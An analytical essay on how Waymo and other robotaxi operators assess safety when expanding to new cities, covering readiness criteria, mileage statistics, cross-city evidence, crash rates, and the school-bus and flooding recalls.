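In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025) describe how the company reviews a new release. The title comes from industry standards, which usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company uses the same analysis for new areas, safety-relevant software updates and new vehicles.

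| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Test results for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a behavioural benchmark |
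| Predicted collision risk | Estimated collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with the traffic rules that apply |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
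| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Open risks above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring after launch, including the power to suspend service |

None of the twelve criteria is perception accuracy. The written requirements may include detection tests, but otherwise a detector that misses more pedestrians in a new city would show up only through the car's behaviour. Judging behaviour makes sense because a miss that doesn't change the driving does no harm, but it is a slow way to find a weak detector. If the software misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car still drives as it should and the miss doesn't affect the behavioural criteria.

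Waymo's internal benchmark for collision avoidance is a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict develop. Reviewers rate the software as better than, equal to or worse than the benchmark in each scenario, then score groups of scenarios, and each group has its own minimum score. The mix of scenarios in a group therefore matters in a new city. If a group of 100 pedestrian scenarios contained only five on wet nights, the software could do worse than the benchmark in all five and still pass.

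The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulations of what near misses could have led to. Suppose specialists take over 40 times in 50,000 miles, and the simulation shows that two collisions would have happened if they hadn't. If there were no real collisions, the predicted rate is 40 per million miles. If the simulation is wrong about just one of those takeovers, the rate becomes 20 or 60. Favarò and colleagues include confidence in the calculation in what reviewers assess.

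Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets for these measures. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some of its benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo evaluates in a new city, but they can't tell from this account what results would be good enough. A later journal version, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, 2026), presents the criteria as a contribution to international discussions about certification.

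### Who approves a launch, and with what limits

At Waymo, each method has an owner, who proposes targets. The Safety Board approves these targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. Each owner then reports on the release, and a steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board makes the final decision to approve or reject the release.

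No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment, but they don't say where or how often. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays an expansion until it has dealt with any critical issues the review finds. A separate team writes the safety case and questions whether the methods work, which gives some protection against wishful thinking, but its members also work for Waymo.

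The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude a condition such as dense fog from the operational design domain, introduce the software gradually in each city, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with the same approved range of rainfall. One may get heavier or less predictable rain within that range, so the same release can carry more risk there.

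A mileage cap limits total harm without making each mile safer. Suppose serious crashes in a new city could happen as often as once per million miles. At that rate, a cap of 100,000 miles would limit the expected number to 0.1, while driving a million miles would make at least one more likely than not. The cap gives the operator time to discover that its prediction was wrong, but only if monitoring picks up warning signs that are more common than serious crashes.

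### Denver and London

Waymo arrived in Denver around September 2025, began driverless rides for employees in summer 2026, and opened to the public about a year after arriving. Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, reports that Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public on 1 September. Nashville had opened a few days earlier, and Las Vegas followed two weeks later. Because Waymo opened these five cities in under a month, it presumably reused much of the same argument that each was ready.

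Denver differs from Waymo's older markets in climate, and also in vehicle and sensors, because most of Waymo's cars there are Ojais, vans with its sixth-generation system. Favarò and colleagues mention extra reviews for a new vehicle or sensor suite. The fleets in San Diego and Las Vegas are also mostly Ojais, which could help identify the cause of a fault. If it appears in all three cities, it probably comes from the vehicle or its software, while a fault that appears only in Denver is more likely to come from the weather or the streets.

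Waymo has moved more slowly in London. It announced its plans for the city in October 2025 (Waymo, 2025), and people began driving its cars there that autumn. About 24 were on the road in January, according to Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026). On 14 April 2026, Waymo announced that it was starting autonomous driving with specialists, after tens of thousands of miles of manual driving.

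Popa reports that Waymo had planned a passenger pilot for April and commercial service for September. By mid-September, no operator had permission to sell driverless rides in London. A launch needs three official approvals, and none was complete in late August. One is the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority, without which the government can't issue a permit. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that the authority had given no date for its guidance on consent, and that no European city yet had a fully driverless passenger service.

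The missing permits only partly explain the delay. Specialists were just starting to supervise the software in the month when the timetable called for passengers. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, blames technical problems as well as disputes inside Transport for London and City Hall. The delay therefore doesn't show that Waymo was ready and officials held it back, or that the software failed in London.

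### How many miles would be enough?

If an event never occurs in 50,000 miles, its true rate could still be 60 per million miles, by the 3/n rule used earlier for California's mileage requirement.

Waymo's London announcement contains enough figures to estimate a human rate for comparison. The company drives about 4 million driverless miles a week in the United States, or 4.57 million in eight days. It estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash in that time and have 92% fewer of them than human drivers. The human rate is therefore about

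1 / (0.92 × 4.57 million) = 0.24 serious-injury crashes per million miles.

After 50,000 miles without a serious-injury crash, the statistical upper limit on a system's rate of such crashes is still 250 times the human rate. A system that had these crashes at ten times the human rate would have an 89% chance of covering that distance without one, so a clean record provides almost no evidence about how often the system has them. The miles that people drive during mapping provide even less, because they don't test the software's driving.

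The next table shows how many clean miles an operator would need to rule out various rates. The last three rows are made-up examples of more frequent events.

| Rate to rule out | Events per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-injury crashes, human rate | 0.24 | 12.6 million |
| Serious-injury crashes, 92% below the human rate | 0.019 | About 160 million |
| An event once every 100,000 miles | 10 | 300,000 |
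| An event once every 10,000 miles | 100 | 30,000 |
| An event once every 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The 24 cars that Waymo had in London in January would take more than 14 years to drive 12.6 million miles at 100 miles a day each. Waymo's American fleet drives that far in just over three weeks. Driverless rides for employees don't add enough miles either. In Denver they lasted two months at most, and even 50 cars driving 100 miles a day each would have covered only 300,000 miles in that time. Even with no serious crashes, the upper limit on the serious-crash rate would be 10 per million miles, about 40 times the human rate.

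A new software release makes the problem worse because, strictly, miles driven with the old version don't prove anything about the new one. A company that updates its software regularly could never accumulate enough miles on one version. Waymo therefore also uses data from earlier approved versions if they behave enough like the new one. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that different sources of data give different degrees of confidence.

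Even Waymo's national record contains few serious crashes. The company had driven 170 million driverless miles by April 2026. Human drivers would have had about 40 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a 92% reduction implies about three. Accounting only for chance, the 95% range for the true reduction is roughly 78% to 98%. This is strong evidence that the cars do better than human drivers overall, but weak evidence about any one city. If a new city supplied 1 million of the 170 million miles and the cars did no better there than human drivers, the expected national total would rise by about 0.2 crashes, which is too small a change to detect.

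### What minor events can show

Operators get an answer much sooner from frequent events. Suppose the software needs a sudden swerve or hard stop once every 1,000 miles in Waymo's established cities. At the same rate, Waymo would expect 50 of these events over 50,000 miles in a new city. Chance alone would produce 65 or more only about 2% of the time, so a rise of around 30% would be visible within weeks.

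Minor and serious events can have different causes. A detector that often reacts to shadows will make the car brake too much, which irritates passengers but seldom injures anyone. A detector that fails to find people lying in the road may cause no minor events for months and then a death. Fixing the first fault would reduce hard stops but not the more serious danger.

Perception scores would add evidence even faster, because every pedestrian the car passes tests the detector. If an operator labelled 10,000 separate pedestrians in the new city and the detector missed 1% of them, the 95% interval would be about 0.8% to 1.2%. The operator could then compare miss rates by distance, light and weather with those from a city where it already operates. The sample would still have to include people in unusual positions, and labelling the same pedestrian in many successive frames would make the sample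 look larger than it is.

### When does evidence from another city count?

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to divide the risk into parts that an operator can check separately:

risk = Σ (how often a scenario occurs × probability of a crash × severity of the crash),

where the sum covers all the scenarios in the operational design domain. An operator can measure the first factor in the new city fairly quickly. The second is the one it has to borrow from elsewhere, because crashes are so rare.

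Suppose pedestrians step out from between parked cars once every 1,000 miles in Phoenix and once every 100 miles in London. In 50,000 miles of London driving, a robotaxi operator would record about 500 of these encounters, enough to estimate their frequency to within 10%. If one encounter in 100,000 ends in a serious-injury crash, they would cause 0.01 such crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.1 in London. The operator can calculate the London figure without London crash data, but only by assuming that the car handles each encounter equally well in both cities.

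A perception model that transfers badly breaks that assumption. If the model detects pedestrians later in London because of the light, their clothes or the narrow streets, the crash probability might triple. The scenario would then contribute 0.3 crashes per million miles, more than the estimated American human rate for all serious-injury crashes. Five hundred encounters would almost certainly include no such crash at either probability, so the operator couldn't detect the increase from the crash count.

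Borrowing evidence from another city is easiest to justify when the vehicle and software are the same and a local test shows that perception works equally well in both cities for the scenario in question. An operator could check, for example, that its cars detect pedestrians as early and from as far away in London as in Phoenix. Evidence about following another car on a dry, straight road probably carries over well. Zebra crossings have different beacons and rules from crossings in the United States, so the operator has to collect evidence about them in Britain.

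Another way to borrow evidence from other cities is to count each mile driven there as a fraction of a local mile. If an American mile were worth a tenth of a London mile, Waymo's 170 million miles would count as 17 million. That is more than the 12.6 million clean miles, meaning miles without a serious-injury crash, needed to match the human rate, although the American record isn't completely clean. At a hundredth, they would count as 1.7 million, and even a clean record would leave an upper limit of about seven times the human rate. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the chosen fraction, and crash counts from a few test cars aren't enough to determine it. If London's drivers have half as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in Waymo's American cities, matching them would also require twice as many clean miles.

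The London Assembly's committee said it was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's complex roads. It had also heard about cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres. Its doubt is reasonable for situations that are specific to London or much more common there. But the American results are still some evidence of safety in London, because braking, steering and much of the software's response to other cars don't depend on the city. Operators could answer the committee more fully by listing London scenarios, with the local evidence for each and the reasons for relying on American evidence for the rest.

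An operator that uses its results in Phoenix to support a launch in London should also accept that a failure in Phoenix weakens the case for London. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways in every market in November 2026, after California banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The company continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo thus treated problems in one state as relevant to Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

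### Wayve and other operators

Waymo normally removes the specialist before it admits the public, but Wayve and Uber opened their London service in September 2026 with a driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which legally need a driver. The service began with 12 cars, according to Kersley. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported that the cars still carried licensed drivers.

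Starting with passengers lets the operator test the cars on real pick-ups outside stations and pubs, and on routes that customers choose, while a person can still correct a mistake. A test team that picks its own routes might never find the places where people most often ask to stop. However, a good crash record from this service would reflect both the software and the driver. To judge whether the software could drive alone, outsiders would need to know how often the driver intervened and what would have happened without those interventions. Wayve's accounts of other cities left out how often drivers intervened.

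Operators that have tested in left-hand traffic have more relevant experience for a city like London. *Waymo to launch self-driving taxis in London in 2026* (New Mobility News, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Baidu and the ride-hailing company Lyft also plan a British robotaxi service. Baidu has tested its Apollo Go cars in Hong Kong, where traffic keeps left. Miles driven in Hong Kong would therefore be better evidence than miles driven in Phoenix of how the cars would handle right turns across oncoming traffic in London, though no better evidence of how they would handle British signs or zebra crossings.

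Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and Waymo both operate in Las Vegas, so their systems could be compared under similar weather, signs and road users. If both companies published their detection rates and near misses by district, a district where both did badly would probably be hard for any system. Poor results from only the newcomer would suggest that its model hadn't yet adapted. The public accounts of Waymo's readiness review and Wayve's expansion don't include perception accuracy by city, so outsiders can't yet compare even a single operator's accuracy between two cities.

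## What has happened after driving systems moved?

Waymo's robotaxis have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in all five areas for which the company publishes a comparison, including the newest two, Austin and Atlanta. They have also illegally passed stopped school buses in those two cities and driven onto flooded roads in at least three. In the failures that Waymo has explained to regulators, the car detected the bus or the water but responded wrongly. Tesla's driver assistance made conspicuous mistakes in its first weeks in China, but there seem to be no public error rates for comparing its performance there with its performance in the United States.

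### Crash rates in old and new cities

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table lists cities in the order Waymo's service opened there and gives the rate of crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. The 95% ranges are based on the number of crashes each rate implies, such as 7 in Atlanta, and account only for random variation.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | 95% range | Human benchmark | Reduction |
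|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.74 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.87 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.12 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 0.26 to 0.93 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 0.33 to 1.67 | 6.44 | 87% |

Rates do not appear to be higher in the newer cities. Austin has the lowest rate of the five, and Atlanta falls between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Atlanta's estimate is uncertain enough that its true rate could be more than twice the average of the three oldest cities, but even that would be only about a quarter of the human benchmark.

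Serious-injury crashes are too rare to compare between cities. Waymo's rates imply three in total, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while human drivers would be expected to have about 57 over the same total distance. Atlanta has had none in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over that distance, and would have none 15% of the time by chance. Austin has also had none, which would happen by chance 3% of the time with human drivers.

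The overall reduction in injury crashes has held steady as the service has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, that found an 80% reduction, and the figure is now 82%. This is only mild evidence about new cities, because Austin and Atlanta account for 11% of the miles. Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparison as late as March 2026 because it had driven too little there, and markets such as Denver and Miami still aren't included.

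### How much depends on the benchmark?

Waymo's injury rates in Los Angeles and Atlanta are almost the same, but the reduction relative to the human benchmark is 65% in Los Angeles and 87% in Atlanta. Nearly all of that difference comes from the benchmark, which is more than twice as high in Atlanta. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how well the software transferred.

Waymo builds the benchmarks from police crash records and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. They cover passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and give more weight to the districts its cars use most, but they don't account for the time of day. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported in every location, although it acknowledges that the share may vary. If it adjusts for this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, removing the adjustment would lower the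 reduction to about 49% in Los Angeles and 81% in Atlanta.

The average human driver is also an easy standard, since the average includes drunk and tired drivers. Insurance data suggest that a somewhat harder standard makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles.

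An independent study supports the overall result but ranks the cities differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) looked at about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin.

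The Austin result is weak evidence because Waymo began limited operation there only in 2024, and the whole study includes just 64 driverless Waymo crashes. San Francisco is harder to explain, since it has the largest reduction in Waymo's injury table but one of the smallest in the institute's results. The institute also counted crashes without injuries, which probably explains part of the difference. Across all cities, it found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's figure.

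Waymo maps each city, trains on local data and suspends service in bad weather. Its crash rates measure how well that whole process works, so none of these figures isolates a perception model's transfer gap. The rates also depend on local drivers. In 88 of the 183 injury crashes, one vehicle ran into the back of another, and in many of these the robotaxi may have been the vehicle in front.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

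In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a news report about a car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left around the bus.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software could treat a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

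A car that slows or stops for a bus has detected it, so the fault was in prediction and decision-making. Training the detector on more pictures of school buses would not have fixed it.

The fault came from a software release, not from the move to a new city, and the recall covered 3,067 cars. But the public reports come mainly from two cities. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 violations documented by Austin's school district and six by Atlanta's public schools. Bus cameras may be part of the reason. At least one Austin bus had cameras that record passing vehicles, and violations in a city without them could have gone unnoticed.

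Differences in state law could also contribute. In California, drivers coming the other way don't have to stop for a school bus if the road has two or more lanes in each direction. In Texas, they generally do unless something such as a median separates the two directions, so the same pass can be legal in Los Angeles and illegal in Austin. Waymo doesn't mention this difference in its report, but Texas's stricter rule would give cars in Austin more chances to break the law.

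NHTSA asked Waymo whether its handling of school buses varies by location and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus. The encounter counts are essential for comparing cities, because 19 violations would be 1% of 1,900 encounters but 0.1% of 19,000.

Testing could probably have found this fault before the release. If a car wrongly drives on in one of every 100 encounters, 300 realistic simulated encounters have a 95% chance of showing the error at least once. Road tests during the summer holidays would have been less useful, because few school buses run then. Waymo identified the first known case through monitoring on 22 September and finished updating the cars eight weeks later, on 17 November.

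### Did the school bus fix work?

Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the software update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo considered the updated software better than human drivers around school buses and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts. A week later, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents since the update. The district provided seven buses for a four-hour test in a parking lot, but two or three more violations followed.

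One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of an undivided road. According to the federal accident investigator's preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

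Perception probably played a part here, since the software seems to have been unsure about the signals. The worker then made the same kind of judgement and got it wrong. Changing how the car yields would not prevent this, and neither would testing only the software. Waymo would also have to test how accurately its remote staff answer such questions from the video they receive.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months beforehand and the period afterwards was much longer. For example, if there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next four, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 3.75.

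Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires a witness or a camera.

### Flooded roads

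The flooding problem is much older than the school bus fault. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty car had to be rescued from high water in San Antonio on 4 April.

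The recall covers 3,791 cars and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness was present when Waymo still operated mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco. Those cities also flood, but the cars probably encountered deep water more often after Waymo expanded into Texas and Georgia. A long record in drier cities would have been poor evidence that the cars could handle deep water.

In the April case, the car detected the danger but didn't respond cautiously enough. Perception and decision-making are hard to separate here, because a camera image can show water without showing how deep it is. At 40 mph, a car braking gently at 3 metres per second squared needs about 53 metres and 6 seconds to stop. The software has to distinguish a puddle from a flood at that distance, because stopping for every puddle would block traffic whenever it rained.

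As a first remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. A month later, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the evening rush hour. Roads flooded before the official alert went out, and several Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo monitors other weather information besides official alerts, but its restrictions evidently came too late for those cars.

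AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a newspaper videographer was riding in a robotaxi that got stuck three times. The second time, she said, it entered a flooded road at normal speed. The car in the recall report had slowed down, so this looks more like a failure to detect the water, though one passenger's account can't establish the cause. Her car then took the lane with more water under a bridge, while other vehicles were getting through in the next lane.

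Waymo suspended service in several cities and resumed in Atlanta after a week. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls a pause the right short-term response but argues that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

Waymo tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet before the storm that stopped its San Francisco service in November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere.

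Validation could have revealed much of this. Engineers can build a shallow flood on a closed course and check whether a car stops. They can also replay past storms to see whether the restrictions would have taken effect before the roads flooded. The public filings don't show whether Waymo did either before it launched in Texas and Georgia.

Similar problems can appear when a system moves to a new type of road within a familiar city. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they could enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026).

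### Tesla in China and Australia

Tesla released driver assistance for city streets in China in late February 2025. Owners soon posted videos of their cars driving in bus lanes and cycle lanes, and some reported fines. Drivers must supervise the system, so they are responsible for such violations.

Tesla had unusual difficulty getting local training data for China. On an earnings call in January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that China did not allow the company to send training video abroad and that the US government did not allow it to train the system in China. Tesla instead used simulation and public internet videos of Chinese streets. Musk also said bus lanes were one of the biggest challenges, because cars may use some of them only at certain hours.

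A bus lane with restricted hours looks the same all day. To use it legally, the software has to read the Chinese text or get the hours from a map, and then check the time. If a car enters at the wrong hour, the software may have misread the sign, failed to act on it or lacked the rule, and a video from inside the car can't show which. Cycle lanes are more likely to cause perception errors, since some in Chinese cities are wide enough to look like an ordinary lane. The United States has both types of lane, but with different lettering and layouts.

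Owners found these errors so quickly that a few days of supervised driving in Chinese cities should have revealed them. Tesla may have known about them and relied on drivers to intervene.

The videos can't provide an error rate, because people are more likely to post a violation than an uneventful trip. They also don't show how later versions of the software perform. A useful test would run each version on the same Chinese routes and count interventions per 100 kilometres, then do the same on comparable American routes.

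Zheng's log of Tesla's system in Queensland, Australia, recorded an average of about five safety-critical events a day. Without a log kept in the same way on American roads, it isn't clear how many of these events were due to the move to Australia.

### Errors that never become incidents

Public reports leave out most of what a perception engineer would want to know. American companies must report certain crashes, but they don't have to publish how far their cars drive, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which releases its mileage voluntarily. Crash reports also omit perception errors that don't lead to a crash, such as a detector missing a pedestrian for a second.

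Such errors could become much more common in a new city without changing its crash record. Waymo had 7 pedestrian injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. At that rate, the expected number in Atlanta's 8.6 million miles would be about 0.2. If the detector missed pedestrians twice as often in Atlanta and this doubled the crash rate, the expected number would be about 0.4. In either case, the most likely result would be no pedestrian injury crashes.
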